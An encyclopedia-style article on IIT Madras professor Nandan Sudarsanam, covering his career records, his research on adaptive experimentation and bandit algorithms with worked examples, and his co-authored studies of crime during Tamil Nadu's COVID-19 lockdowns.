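# Nandan Sudarsanam: career, research, teaching and public remarks on AI

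## Education, early career and posts at IIT Madras

Nandan Sudarsanam is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, a public university in Chennai, India. He works on experimentation and machine learning. He studies how to plan trials that show which inputs affect a result, and how an algorithm should choose among options while it is still learning which works best. Before he became an academic, he worked in high-frequency trading in New York. According to his biography at the institute's AI school, IIT Madras' *Nandan Sudarsanam*, the problems and data he works with come from fields including finance, urban mobility and criminology.

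### IIT Madras and four of its units

The Government of India established IIT Madras in 1959. In 2019 it had more than 550 faculty members and 9,000 students, according to the German engineering company Bosch. Sudarsanam's name appears in four parts of the institute, which share staff and in some cases have similar names.

His connection with the Department of Management Studies (DoMS) is the oldest of the four. The department runs MBA and executive MBA programmes and trains research students. IIT Madras groups its faculty by subject, such as finance, marketing, operations and information systems. It also offers a dual degree in quantitative finance, a field close to Sudarsanam's work in New York.

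The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (RBCDSAI) draws its members from several departments. IIT Madras founded it in August 2017 to expand research, education and outreach in both fields, as India Education Diary reported in *IIT Madras Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence looks* (2019). It formally opened in 2019, when Bosch promised 200 million rupees (about 2.5 million euros) over five years. The centre planned foundational research on deep learning, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) and models that people can interpret. Applied work was to begin in manufacturing, finance, smart cities, and biology and health care. The centre's head, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, also wanted to build a public portal of curated Indian data sets. Ravindran has written papers with Sudarsanam,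 and two of the applied fields, finance and cities, overlap with Sudarsanam's own.

Ravindran also heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which IIT Madras had set up by December 2023. In a newspaper article that month, *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence*, Ravindran (2023) gave the reasons for the centre. People need explanations of a model's decisions that make sense in their own field, and buyers need to know how often a system will fail. India also has its own forms of discrimination, such as prejudice against certain castes, which researchers cannot detect in a model simply by borrowing Western accounts of bias. The centre groups these questions into three themes (making AI understandable, AI and safety, and AI and society) and works as a consortium with companies, government, lawyers and social scientists.

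IIT Madras founded the newest unit, the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (WSAI), in 2024 to bring together faculty with different specialities in data science and AI to work on problems that matter to society. Its *Core-Faculty* roster lists 19 people, including Sudarsanam and Ravindran.

### Degrees and work in industry

Sudarsanam's DoMS profile, IIT Madras' *Dr. Nandan Sudarsanam*, is the fullest account of his career. He earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Shanmugha College of Engineering in 2003. He then moved to the United States, where he completed a master's degree in industrial engineering and management at Oklahoma State University in 2005 and a doctorate in engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2008.

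MIT awarded doctorates in engineering systems through its Engineering Systems Division, which ran from 1998 to 30 June 2015. The division studied large systems in which technology and human organisation are hard to separate, and its students combined methods from engineering, management and the social sciences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Engineering Systems Division* gives the example of research on how to allocate airport and airspace resources, where a solution has to work for the airlines, the regulators and the public as well as technically. The division's teachers came from the School of Engineering, the Sloan School of Management and the humanities and social sciences. According to MIT's *Engineering Systems Division (ESD)*, it aimed to define engineering systems as a new field of study and to bring a view of whole systems into engineering education. After it closed, many of its courses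 continued in other units, including the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society.

Sudarsanam moved from mechanical engineering to a management department and an AI school, but these changes of subject seem less abrupt because the division's programme already crossed those boundaries. His 2008 thesis, *Ensembles of Adaptive One-Factor at-a-Time experiments*, was about methods for running experiments. Its library record also lists Daniel D. Frey, with whom Sudarsanam was still publishing in 2022.

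In these years he interned as a researcher at Ford Motor Company in Detroit in the summer of 2006 and at Bank of America in Boston in the winter of 2008. From 2009 to 2013 he worked in quantitative research at Rackson Asset Management in New York. IIT Madras describes the work there as high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. Quantitative researchers in such firms look for statistical patterns in market data and turn them into trading rules.

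### Appointments at IIT Madras

IIT Madras's annual report for 2013–14 lists Sudarsanam as Visiting Assistant Professor in Mathematics from 1 October 2013. He joined DoMS as Assistant Professor on 18 July 2014. He was one of 24 people IIT Madras appointed at that rank in the 2014–15 reporting year.

Sudarsanam arrived at IIT Madras as a visitor in 2013, and his regular appointment began in 2014. IIT Madras' *Submitted Institute Data for NIRF'2026'*, which the institute sent to the education ministry for the 2026 national university ranking, gives his joining date as 18 July 2014. The data seem to leave out visiting posts as a rule, since they give the same July 2014 date for Atul Narayan, a civil engineer who also came as a visitor in 2013 and received a regular post on the same day as Sudarsanam.

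His biography at the AI school lists five years at the trading firm Rackson, which is probably a rounded figure. The DoMS profile dates his time there from 2009 to 2013, and if he left before his visiting post began in October 2013, he worked there for at most four years and nine months. The IIT Madras ranking data give him 192 months of professional experience. Entries for recent arrivals indicate that the count runs to about the end of July 2025, so 132 of those months came after his regular appointment and 60 before it. Those 60 months would have begun in the middle of 2009, which is consistent with a little over four years of trading followed by most of a year as a visitor.

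He has since risen from assistant professor to professor. The date of his promotion to professor is less certain than the date he joined, but it came before the institute compiled its data for the 2026 ranking. The institute compiled that data no earlier than 24 June 2025, because the list includes a visitor who arrived that day.

### Core membership of RBCDSAI

Alongside his post in DoMS, Sudarsanam is a "core member" of the Bosch-funded centre, according to RBCDSAI's *Nandan Sudarsanam*. The term most likely refers to faculty who hold a post in a department and do part of their research and outreach through the centre, rather than to a separate job. In 2019 the centre also used it for Raghunathan Rengaswamy, then a professor of chemical engineering. Sudarsanam may also help run the centre. Its website has the profile cited above under "People" and another copy under "Management", but neither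 names an office that he holds. IIT Madras' *Nandan Sudarsanam*, on the institute's separate site for research initiatives, lists him as a principal investigator, the usual term for someone who leads a research project, and gives his department as Management Studies.

Sudarsanam's outreach as a member of the centre is easier to document. On 29 August 2019 the centre and LatentView Analytics, a data analytics company, held a conclave at IIT Madras on AI in manufacturing and the automotive industry. About 20 speakers addressed more than 250 participants, four-fifths of whom came from industry. Sessions covered factories, worker training and vehicle design. Sudarsanam moderated the panel in the last session, which was on AI-driven automotive services. The panellists were Srinivas Aravapalli, the chief executive of Blue Binaries, Shivalik Prasad, a director at Spinclabs, and Senthil Murugan,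 a senior manager at LatentView.

Ravindran said at the time that the centre held an event every month and that wider adoption of AI was one of its main mandates. Sudarsanam contributed directly to that mandate by moderating a panel of company speakers. India Education Diary quoted Ravindran and Rengaswamy but not Sudarsanam, so little can be learned from the event about his views on AI in cars.

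### Conflicting titles and departments

Sources give Sudarsanam three different ranks and two different departments. His profile at the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) adds to the confusion, as do his listing in IIT Madras's Department of Data Science and AI and his entry in Vidwan, an Indian database of researchers. The Vidwan entry exists in an older and a newer version, both from IRINS.

| Record | Rank | Department | Clue to its age |
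|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Madras, DoMS profile | Professor | DoMS | Newest publication is from 2023 |
| IIT Madras, DoMS faculty list | Professor | DoMS | Copyright line of 2025 |
| IIT Madras, national ranking data | Professor | None given | Includes an arrival of June 2025 |
| IIT Madras, WSAI profile | Professor | DoMS | Biography identical to RBCDSAI's |
| Centre for Responsible AI | Professor | Data Science and AI | Copyright line of 2026 |
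| IIT Madras, Data Science and AI listing | Assistant Professor | Data Science and AI | Unfinished, with a placeholder phone number |
| RBCDSAI | Associate Professor | DoMS | Copyright line of 2026 |
| IRINS, newer Vidwan entry | Assistant Professor | DoMS | Citation count higher than in the older version |

The profiles are undated, and the clues in the table don't firmly establish when they were written. Many websites update the year in the copyright line automatically, so a page marked 2026 can contain text written years earlier. The DoMS profile also appears at a second address, as IIT Madras' *Dr. Nandan Sudarsanam*, and both copies list no publications after 2023. This may mean that nobody has added to the list since then, but it doesn't show when the title at the top of the page was written.

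The evidence that Sudarsanam is a full professor is strong. He would have held the lower titles earlier in his career, so outdated web entries would explain them. Between the two versions of his Vidwan entry, his citation count rose from 145 to 201 while his title stayed at assistant professor, which suggests that the count updates automatically and the title does not. The ranking data carry particular weight because they are a formal return to a ministry and any errors in them mostly understate rank. At least six of his DoMS colleagues, including Rahul Marathe and Usha Mohan, have a lower title there than on the department's own list, and only Prathamesh Vivek Kittur has a higher one. The ranking data are therefore unlikely to have listed Sudarsanam as a professor too early.

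His department is less certain. DoMS, RBCDSAI and WSAI all list him as a member of DoMS, but the RBCDSAI and WSAI biographies count as one source because their text is identical and only the rank above it differs. That source also seems to be old, since the WSAI biography does not mention WSAI. Someone probably wrote it before 2024 and carried it over.

The department's own records are better evidence. The DoMS faculty list includes him, with a departmental telephone number, and his profile gives his office there as room 306. The list also seems to be maintained, since it gives higher ranks for at least six of his colleagues.

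CeRAI, however, describes him as a professor "at the Data Science and AI department", and he has an email address from that department. The department and WSAI appear to be closely connected, perhaps two names for one unit, since the school's office uses the same email domain. His place among the school's core faculty also suggests that he belongs to the department, but it does not show that he left DoMS. The school is meant to bring together people with different specialities, and Ravindran and Rengaswamy, who are also on its roster, belonged to other departments in 2019.

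Most of this evidence suggests that Sudarsanam is a professor based in DoMS with a second role as core faculty in WSAI. CeRAI would then be describing the second role as if it were his only one. However, he may have transferred to the new department, and DoMS may not yet have taken him off its list. An entry in a later annual report, like the one that dates his 2014 appointment, would settle the matter.

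## Research on experiments and learning algorithms

Much of Sudarsanam's research is about how to experiment with several settings of a machine or a service when each trial takes time or money and the results are noisy. The experimenter has to decide which trials to run, and when to stop and use what they have learned. At MIT he worked on this problem for engineers improving a design. At IIT Madras he turned to systems already in use, where each trial also produces a gain or a loss.

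### Factorial designs and changing one factor at a time

A factor is an input that the experimenter can set, such as a temperature or an amount of fertiliser. If each factor has two levels, statisticians usually write the levels as +1 and −1, or just + and −. The main effect of a factor is the change in the average result when the factor moves from − to +. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

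As an illustration, take an invented system with three factors whose output should be as high as possible:

y = 10 + 2A + B − C + 1.5AB

The last term is an interaction. Moving A from − to + adds 1 to the output when B is at − and 7 when B is at +. The best setting of A, B and C is (+, +, −), which gives 15.5.

A full factorial design tries every combination, which takes eight trials here. To find the main effect of A, the experimenter averages the four results with A at + (12) and subtracts the average of the four with A at − (8). Every trial contributes to every estimate, so random errors partly cancel. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced such designs in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station. His superior there, Sir John Russell, believed that an experiment should address only one question at a time. Daniel Frey, Sudarsanam's doctoral supervisor, explained in a 2008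 lecture (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lec 18*) that Fisher could show that a three-factor design was twice as efficient as single-factor experiments.

However, each added factor doubles the number of trials in a full factorial design, so seven factors need 128. Experimenters therefore often run only a balanced fraction of the combinations, which can make an interaction look like a main effect, a problem called confounding. Suppose an experimenter tries only (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +) in the example. In these trials, the product AB always has the same sign as C, so the effect of C appears to be +1 when it is really −2. The experimenter would choose (+, +, +) and get 13.5 instead of 15.5.

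Adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation (aOFAT) is closer to Russell's advice. The experimenter measures a starting point, changes one factor and measures again, keeping the change if the result improves and reversing it otherwise. The experimenter then repeats this with each remaining factor, changing each one once. From (−, −, −), where y = 9.5, setting A to + raises y to 10.5 and then setting B to + raises it to 15.5, so the experimenter keeps both changes. Setting C to + lowers y to 13.5, so the experimenter sets C back to −. This reaches the best setting in four trials without estimating the interaction. With seven factors, it would take eight trials.

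By the 1990s, textbooks treated one-at-a-time methods as obsolete. Frey returned to them after looking into reliability problems at a farm equipment maker, where engineers had never finished more than half of their planned experiments. An aOFAT experiment abandoned partway still leaves usable results, so Frey's group wanted to know how likely cancellation had to be for the method to be worthwhile. In the cases they studied, aOFAT still did better when they lowered the assumed probability from 50% to zero.

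A broader check used 66 responses from published full factorial experiments. In the lecture slides *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, Frey (2008) reported that aOFAT gave more improvement on average than a fractional design when random error was below a quarter of the combined factor effects, or when interactions were above a quarter of them. With strong interactions and no error, aOFAT achieved 86% of the possible improvement, compared with 67% for the fractional design. With mild interactions and very large errors, the fractional design did better, achieving 75% to aOFAT's 69%. Frey and Wang (2006) had already proved theorems about the size of the gain in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement*. Part of the explanation is that every comparison includes whatever interactions are active at the time, so a large interaction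 has a good chance of ending up in the experimenter's favour even though nobody has measured it separately.

### The thesis on combining several experiments

A single aOFAT is vulnerable to error because each decision rests on a comparison of two trials. If the experimenter in the illustration misread the second trial as 9.3 instead of 10.5, they would return A to −. Setting B to + would then give 8.5 and setting C to + would give 7.5, so they would reverse those changes too and end at the starting settings, with a result of 9.5.

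Sudarsanam (2008) proposed running several aOFATs on the same system and combining their conclusions. The idea came from ensemble methods in data mining, which build many similar predictors and combine their predictions. The aOFATs differ in their starting points or in the order in which they change the factors.

Two more runs show how this can correct the result in the example. From (+, +, +), where y = 13.5, changing A or B lowers y, but setting C to − raises it to 15.5. From (+, −, +), where y = 8.5, changing A doesn't help, setting B to + gives 13.5, and then setting C to − gives 15.5. The experimenter then takes a majority vote on each factor. Two of the three runs end with A and B at +, and all three end with C at −, so the vote selects (+, +, −), the best setting, even though one run failed completely.

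These three runs take 12 trials, more than the eight in a full factorial design, but the method becomes attractive with more factors. Four aOFATs on seven factors take 32 trials, the same as a quarter-size fractional design. There are also other ways to combine the runs. In the MIT lecture, Frey mentioned simply taking the best of the four, and the abstract of his Harvard talk that December, *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments* (Frey, 2008), describes weighted voting.

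Sudarsanam tested the proposal with a probability model and a case study. The model generates many artificial systems with patterns typical of real ones. For example, only a few factors matter much, and interactions are usually smaller than main effects. The case study was on reducing drag in a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil. It probably used data from Lloyd (1974), *Parameters Contributing to Power Loss in Disengaged Wet Clutches*, which reports a full factorial experiment on seven parameters. Sudarsanam and Frey cited that paper when they later published the work. With results for all 128 combinations, a researcher can try any experimental plan on the existing data.

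The ensemble's expected improvement was about 10% higher on average than that of factorial designs using the same resources, 15% higher at best and equal at worst. This held across different levels of error, budgets and simulated systems. Sudarsanam also tried combining several small factorial designs, which worked less well than combining aOFATs, so reacting to results along the way seems to matter, not just pooling experiments. Frey said in the lecture that the ensemble's lead grows as errors get larger, whereas a single aOFAT eventually loses its advantage.

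Sudarsanam and Frey gave the same figures in *Using ensemble techniques to advance adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation* (2011). A 10% gain is useful but fairly modest, and the gain at any particular factory depends on how closely the factory resembles the simulated systems.

The two also applied aOFAT to robust design, which aims to make products less sensitive to conditions that their makers can't control, such as humidity. At each setting of the controllable factors, the experimenter runs a small factorial design over the uncontrolled ones, and keeps a change if it makes the product more consistent. In four case studies, including sheet-metal spinning and paper aeroplanes, the method achieved more than 80% of the potential improvement on average, according to *An Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Method for Robust Parameter Design* (2008). The starting settings mattered. In the sheet-metal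 case, aOFAT beat the standard design at every level of error if engineers could guess the better setting of each factor 75% of the time.

### How much to experiment on a live system

A bad trial on a live system might lose a sale or give a patient the worse treatment, whereas in a laboratory it does no more harm than a good one. Researchers measure the total loss as regret, which is the reward from always using the best option minus the reward actually obtained.

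A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose there are 1,000 units and two treatments, one of which is better by 1 point per unit, and individual results have a standard deviation of 2. The experimenter tries each treatment on n units and gives the apparent winner to the remaining units. With n = 10, the expected regret is about 139, mostly because the wrong treatment wins 13% of the time. With n = 50, it falls to about 56. With n = 200, it rises to 200 because the experiment gives 200 units the worse treatment.

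Real experimenters don't know the gap between treatments in advance. In *Conducting Non-Adaptive Experiments in a Live Setting*, Sudarsanam, Chandran and Frey (2019) therefore started with a probability distribution over the possible treatment means and looked for the sample size with the lowest expected regret. They solved the case of two treatments with normally distributed noise, then extended it to any number of treatments. For the journal version, Sudarsanam and colleagues added treatments whose likely values differ from the start. They found that the best sample size varied widely with the number of units and the experimental environment.

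In *Optimal replicates for designed experiments under the online framework*, Sudarsanam, Pitchai Kannu and Frey (2019) studied how many times to repeat a factorial design when the supply of units is finite. Across all two-level designs with up to seven factors, the best share of units to use for the experiment ranged from 1% to 20%. Following their recommendation gave a cumulative improvement 80% to 95% greater than choosing the number of repeats at random. That is a weak comparison, because an experienced engineer is unlikely to choose at random, and the gain over a sensible rule of thumb could be much smaller.

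### Linear bandits for designed experiments

These plans fix the amount of experimentation beforehand. An alternative is to keep learning after deployment, which makes the task a multi-armed bandit problem. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and receives a reward each time, and the goal is to keep regret low. Many bandit algorithms choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the option's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. They can therefore choose an option because it has done well or because it has been tried too rarely to rule out.

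Seven treatments that doctors can combine freely give 128 options, and learning about each one separately would be slow. A linear bandit assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features and learns the weights, so each trial can improve estimates for many combinations at once. In *Linear Bandit algorithms using the Bootstrap* (2016), Sudarsanam and Ravindran used 28 features for this case: seven main effects and 21 two-way interactions. They used a 32-trial fractional factorial design to collect the algorithm's first data, drawing on the factorial designs in Sudarsanam's earlier work.

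Sudarsanam and Ravindran proposed a new way to calculate the margin for uncertainty. Existing methods assume that extreme errors are rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Their approach instead uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The X-Random algorithm draws past trials at random, allowing repeats, and fits a linear model to each new sample. It then predicts the reward of all 128 combinations from each fitted model, takes a high percentile of the predictions for each combination, and tries the combination with the highest value. Another version, X-Fixed, keeps the past inputs and resamples only the errors around the fitted model.

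They tested X-Random and X-Fixed on 10,000 simulated systems with more extreme errors than the older methods assume. The systems also contained three-way interactions that the algorithms did not model, because real experimenters also miss features. X-Random had lower regret than three established algorithms at every noise level, and in some settings its regret was less than half that of the best competitor. X-Fixed did particularly well when there were few trials. With normally distributed errors, however, the new methods were only about as good as the old ones.

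The 2016 evidence was experimental. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) notes that bootstrap methods for linear bandits had lacked theoretical guarantees. It proves that the regret of a related algorithm, which resamples errors, grows more slowly than the number of trials. This result supports the general approach but does not necessarily apply to X-Random, which resamples whole trials.

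In *Using Linear Stochastic Bandits to extend traditional offline Designed Experiments*, Sudarsanam and Ravindran asked whether a company should continue experimenting after a conventional designed experiment. They compared two linear bandit algorithms, the established OFUL and their own LGUCBand, with three approaches that analyse the experiment once and stop learning. In simulations based on published engineering experiments, continued learning brought substantial long-term gains with little short-term loss.

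### Efficient-UCBV

Sudarsanam also worked on bandit problems without features. *Efficient-UCBV* (2017), which he wrote with Mukherjee, Naveen and Ravindran, aims to fix two weaknesses in an earlier algorithm, UCB-Improved. UCB-Improved wastes trials by trying all surviving options equally often, and it is slow to drop the bad ones.

Efficient-UCBV keeps an average and an estimate of variance for each option. At each step it does the following:

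1. It calculates a margin for uncertainty around each average. The margin shrinks as the algorithm tries the option more often and is slightly wider if the option's rewards vary more.
2. It tries the option with the highest upper bound.
3. It permanently drops any option whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound among the survivors.

When one option remains, the algorithm uses it for all the remaining trials.

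The paper gives two upper bounds on expected regret. Let K be the number of options, T the number of trials, Δ the smallest gap between the best option and any other, and σ² the largest variance. The first bound depends on the gap and is of order Kσ² log(TΔ²/K)/Δ. The second holds for any gap and is of order √(KT), which matches the best algorithms known at the time. Both bounds require rewards between 0 and 1 and at least K^2.4 trials, and the algorithm requires T in advance.

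The factor σ² in the gap-dependent limit is doubtful. The proof obtains it by replacing 4σ² + 4 with 20σ², which is valid only if σ² is at least 1/4, but a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Without that step, the same argument gives a limit of order K log(TΔ²/K)/Δ. That is still better than the limit for UCB-Improved, but it does not show that the algorithm benefits from low variance. The formula for the margin also allows little benefit, because it adds 2 to the estimated variance, so the variance can change the margin's width by only about 6%.

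The √(KT) limit has an additional term of order K⁵/T^(1/4), which is very large when there are many options. In two of the paper's simulations, with 100 options and 400,000 trials, this term alone exceeds the greatest possible regret, so the limit is uninformative there.

In four simulations, Efficient-UCBV had lower regret than the other UCB algorithms tested, including UCB-V, which also uses variance. One simulation resembled choosing web advertisements: over 60,000 trials, 19 options gave a reward 7% of the time and one did so 10% of the time. The other three were larger. But the researchers had designed the tests themselves, and some were meant to show where particular competitors fail.

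An outside comparison gave more mixed results. Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, tested eight algorithms on problems with only two options and rewards of 0 or 1. Each algorithm ran for a million trials, and each run was repeated 100 times. The table gives average regret for four of the algorithms, so lower numbers are better.

| Success rates of the two options | Efficient-UCBV | UCB | UCB-V | UCB-Tuned |
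|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 47.7 | 238.2 | 109.9 | 30.7 |
| 89.5% and 90% | 461.4 | 1,127.2 | 346.6 | 212.2 |
| 89% and 89.5% | 476.3 | 1,172.6 | 367.7 | 226.1 |

Efficient-UCBV easily beat plain UCB in all three scenarios, but it lost to UCB-Tuned every time and to UCB-V when the options were nearly equal. UCB-Tuned is an older algorithm that also uses variance, and Mukherjee and colleagues had not included it in their tests. The small influence of variance on Efficient-UCBV's margin may help explain the losses. However, an algorithm built to discard weak options has little opportunity to benefit from doing so when there are only two. Wolf's results are evidence against treating Efficient-UCBV as the best general choice, but they don't show how it compares when there are dozens of options.

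### Active learning with human heuristics

More recently, Sudarsanam has worked on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. This is closely related to his earlier work, because each label is a costly trial and the algorithm is designed to pick the most informative one. IIT Madras lists two of his papers on people who label by heuristics, or rules of thumb: *Active learning with human heuristics: an algorithm robust to labeling bias* and *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics*. For instance, someone who judges loan applicants by income alone would consistently misjudge people whose income is misleading, and collecting more labels would not cancel those mistakes as it would random noise.

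### From models to working systems

Proofs depend on their assumptions and simulations on the systems their designers generated, so neither can establish that a particular factory or clinic meets the conditions. The bandit models described above assume that each option's average reward stays the same and that the result arrives before the next choice, but customers' tastes change and a hospital may wait months for an outcome. To use the sample-size results, an experimenter also needs a reasonable guess beforehand about how much the treatments are likely to differ.

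Frey acknowledged similar limits for aOFAT. It needs results one after another, so it suits engineers who modify a single prototype. It is poorly suited to crops, which take a season to grow, or to manufacturing steps that process many samples at once. Drift in a measuring instrument can also bias the comparison between early and late trials, though Frey thought this was no worse than ordinary error if the starting points and order were random.

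The main trade-off is between improving a system and understanding it. An aOFAT experiment can find a better setting without showing which factor or interaction was responsible. Frey thought this was acceptable for a car engine that has to meet an emissions standard within three months, but recommended factorial designs when other engineers will reuse the findings. Such reuse may be rare. When Frey's group contacted people at Ford about unclear entries in the company's database of past experiments, almost all replied that nobody had called about their experiment before.

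## Studies of crime, road injuries and other Indian records

In March 2020 the government of Tamil Nadu, a state of about 78 million people, ordered everyone to stay at home. The order left no unaffected group for comparison, which made a designed experiment impossible, so Sudarsanam and his co-authors studied the effect on crime by estimating how much crime police would have recorded without the pandemic.

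RBCDSAI hosted the project, which first covered March to August 2020. IIT Madras' *The Effect of COVID 19 on Crime* names Sudarsanam and his DoMS colleague Rahul Marathe as investigators. They wanted to separate the effect of fear of infection from that of government restrictions, and to learn why the number of distress calls to the police differs from the number of crimes police register.

Sudarsanam's main co-author was Kandaswamy Paramasivan, a former Director General of Police and former head of the state's anti-corruption directorate. He belongs to the Indian Police Service's 1989 batch and studied for a doctorate at IIT Madras from 2016 to 2022, according to IIT Madras' *P. Kandaswamy IPS (Retd.)*. He became a professor of practice at the institute in September 2023. IIT Madras' *Dr. Kandaswamy Paramasivan* lists him as a professor of practice in DoMS, but another copy of the profile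 lists him as guest faculty.

It is not entirely clear who led the research. Jain (2021), in *Cybercrimes and crime against women increased while other crimes declined*, traces it to Sudarsanam's question of whether hard times drive people to crime or lockdowns keep offenders at home. But Paramasivan is the first author of the papers on property crime, violence, distress calls and road injuries. According to the statement of contributions in the violence paper, Paramasivan came up with the idea and wrote the first draft, and Saish Jaiswal and Rahul Subburaj handled the software. Sudarsanam refined the core ideas and inferences and edited the text, so in that paper at least, his role was closer to advising than to building models.

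### How counterfactual prediction works

Most of the project's data come from First Information Reports (FIRs), the documents that open a police investigation in India. Simple comparisons of averages before and during the pandemic can mislead. For example, Tamil Nadu police registered 12 cases of child sexual abuse a day during the pandemic and 5.8 a day in the rest of 2010–2022, but the lower average includes years with no cases because the law under which police register them dates from 2012. The group studied these cases separately in *Prolonged school closure during the pandemic time in successive waves of COVID-19*, by Paramasivan, Raj and colleagues.

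Counterfactual prediction takes such trends into account. The researchers first fit a model of the long-term trend and seasonal pattern to daily counts from 2010 to 2019. They then test it on the period from 1 January to 22 March 2020, before the lockdown. If the errors are acceptable, they extend the forecast through the lockdown, subtract it from the recorded count, and treat the difference as the effect of the lockdown.

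*Understanding the role of mobility in the recorded levels of violent crimes* (Paramasivan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) reports both forecast and actual bus traffic. For the complete lockdown of 23 March to 30 April 2020, the model predicted 16,059 buses a day, but only 3,654 ran, 77% below the forecast.

### Property crime

In *Empirical evidence of the impact of mobility on property crimes*, Paramasivan, Subburaj and colleagues (2022) applied the method to robbery, burglary and theft. They used DeepAR, a neural network that processes a series one day at a time, keeps information from earlier days and predicts a range of likely values for the next. In the test period, its total error was 14% of recorded thefts, 29% of burglaries and 36% of robberies. It was more accurate than four older methods for theft and burglary, but two of them were slightly more accurate for robbery.

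In the first complete lockdown, theft was 80% below the forecast. Police had registered about 54 thefts a day before the pandemic, so if the forecast was close to that average, they registered about 11 a day during the lockdown. That fall is far too large to be ordinary forecasting error. Smaller differences, such as the 6% fall in robbery during the partial lockdown of April 2021, are less certain.

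The researchers explain the falls by routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs an offender, a suitable target and no one present who can prevent it. Fewer people were on the streets to be robbed, and residents at home could guard their houses. Phone-location data from Google fit this account. Visits to shops and places of recreation fell by 80% in the first complete lockdown and by 60% in the second, and property crime also fell less the second time.

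Robbery then rose to 30% above the forecast in September 2020 and 56% above it in September 2021, after the government had lifted most restrictions. The paper suggests unemployment as a cause. Tamil Nadu's unemployment rate reached 49.8% in April 2020 but had fallen to 12.2% by that June, more than a year before the larger rise in robbery. This timing makes unemployment a weak explanation unless households took that long to run out of money.

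### Violent crime and movement

In the 2024 paper, the group studied murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault and rioting. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table compares the recorded counts with the forecasts from the two studies, on property crime and violent crime.

| Offence | Complete lockdown, March–April 2020 | Complete lockdown, May–June 2021 | Training data for the 2021 forecast end in |
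|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | −80% | −64% | 2019 |
| Robbery | −83% | −67% | 2019 |
| Burglary | −69% | −59% | 2019 |
| Aggravated assault | −62% | −16% | 2020 |
| Murder | −31% | −4% | 2020 |
| Attempted murder | −23% | −4% | 2020 |
| Rioting | −15% | −5% | 2020 |

Violence seems to have fallen much less in 2021 than in 2020, but the last column indicates that the table may considerably understate the true effect in 2021. The researchers trained a second violence model on data up to December 2020, which included the first lockdown, so its forecasts could not show what would have happened without a lockdown. It forecast only 6,676 buses a day for the 2021 lockdown, although about 17,000 a day had run earlier that year. The actual figure, 5,665, was therefore only 15% below the forecast, and the number of passengers was 22% above its forecast.

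The paper's main conclusion is that movement and violence are related only when movement falls below a threshold, which it does not quantify. During the first complete lockdown, there were more assaults on days when more buses ran, with a correlation of 0.74. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2022, the correlation was about zero for buses but 0.46 for passengers, so the relationship doesn't disappear entirely in normal times.

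The partial lockdown of May 2020 also complicates the threshold. Assaults rebounded to 4% above the forecast, while bus use was still 74% below its forecast, with no more passengers than in April. Google's data, however, show visits to five kinds of public place recovering from 60% to 39% below normal, so the threshold could lie between those figures. But shops selling alcohol also reopened for limited hours. More drinking could have caused some of the rebound, and the study did not separate this effect from that of increased movement.

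### Fewer crimes or fewer reports

FIRs count only the crimes that police register, which may be fewer than those committed. The property-crime paper first argues that this doesn't affect its conclusions, because victims also failed to report crimes before the pandemic. This holds only if victims keep reporting the same share of crimes. Suppose 100 thefts occur and victims report half. If thefts fall to 40 and victims still report half, the record falls from 50 to 20, the same 60% drop as in actual thefts. If victims now report only a quarter, the record falls to 10, an apparent drop of 80%.

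Paramasivan and colleagues acknowledge that fear of infection and busy police may have reduced registrations, but they did not measure by how much. They say this would only amplify their findings. Under-reporting would exaggerate the falls during lockdowns, but it could also contribute to the rises afterwards if victims waited to report. The 2024 paper gives the problem more weight, noting that complainants have to appear at a police station for an investigation and that hospitals and police were occupied with the pandemic. Its murder figures are probably the most reliable evidence that violence itself fell, since a killing is less likely than an assault to go unrecorded.

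Distress calls offer a partial check on crime registrations, because a victim can call from home. If a crime becomes rarer, both should fall, but if victims can't reach a station, registrations should fall while calls hold steady or rise. In *Crime registration and distress calls during COVID-19*, Paramasivan, Sudarsanam and colleagues compared calls to the police control room with registrations across six categories of crime, using data from January 2018 onward. They used Bayesian structural time series, which describe a series as a sum of parts such as trend and season and give a probability range for each forecast.

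For most offences, registrations and calls moved together, which supports the view that many crimes became rarer. But in the partial lockdown of 2020, registrations of crimes against women and of missing persons fell while calls rose. According to Jain, the researchers believed that restricted movement was the main reason women and elderly people could not register complaints. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper reports the divergence for the partial lockdown, when people could move more freely than in the earlier full lockdown. The paper also points to police failing to register crimes, which is notable because a serving officer led the group.

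Call counts can also mislead. A woman may phone instead of walking to a police station, and one incident can produce several calls. Some women can't phone safely. In The Caravan's *Lockdown and domestic violence*, a counsellor said that calls to her organisation fell from 25–30 a week to five or six because women were shut in with their abusers. The Quint's *How TN Cops are Keeping an Eye on Domestic Abuse During Lockdown* reported that Tamil Nadu police received many blank calls, perhaps for the same reason. A rise in calls is therefore stronger evidence of a change in violence than a fall is.

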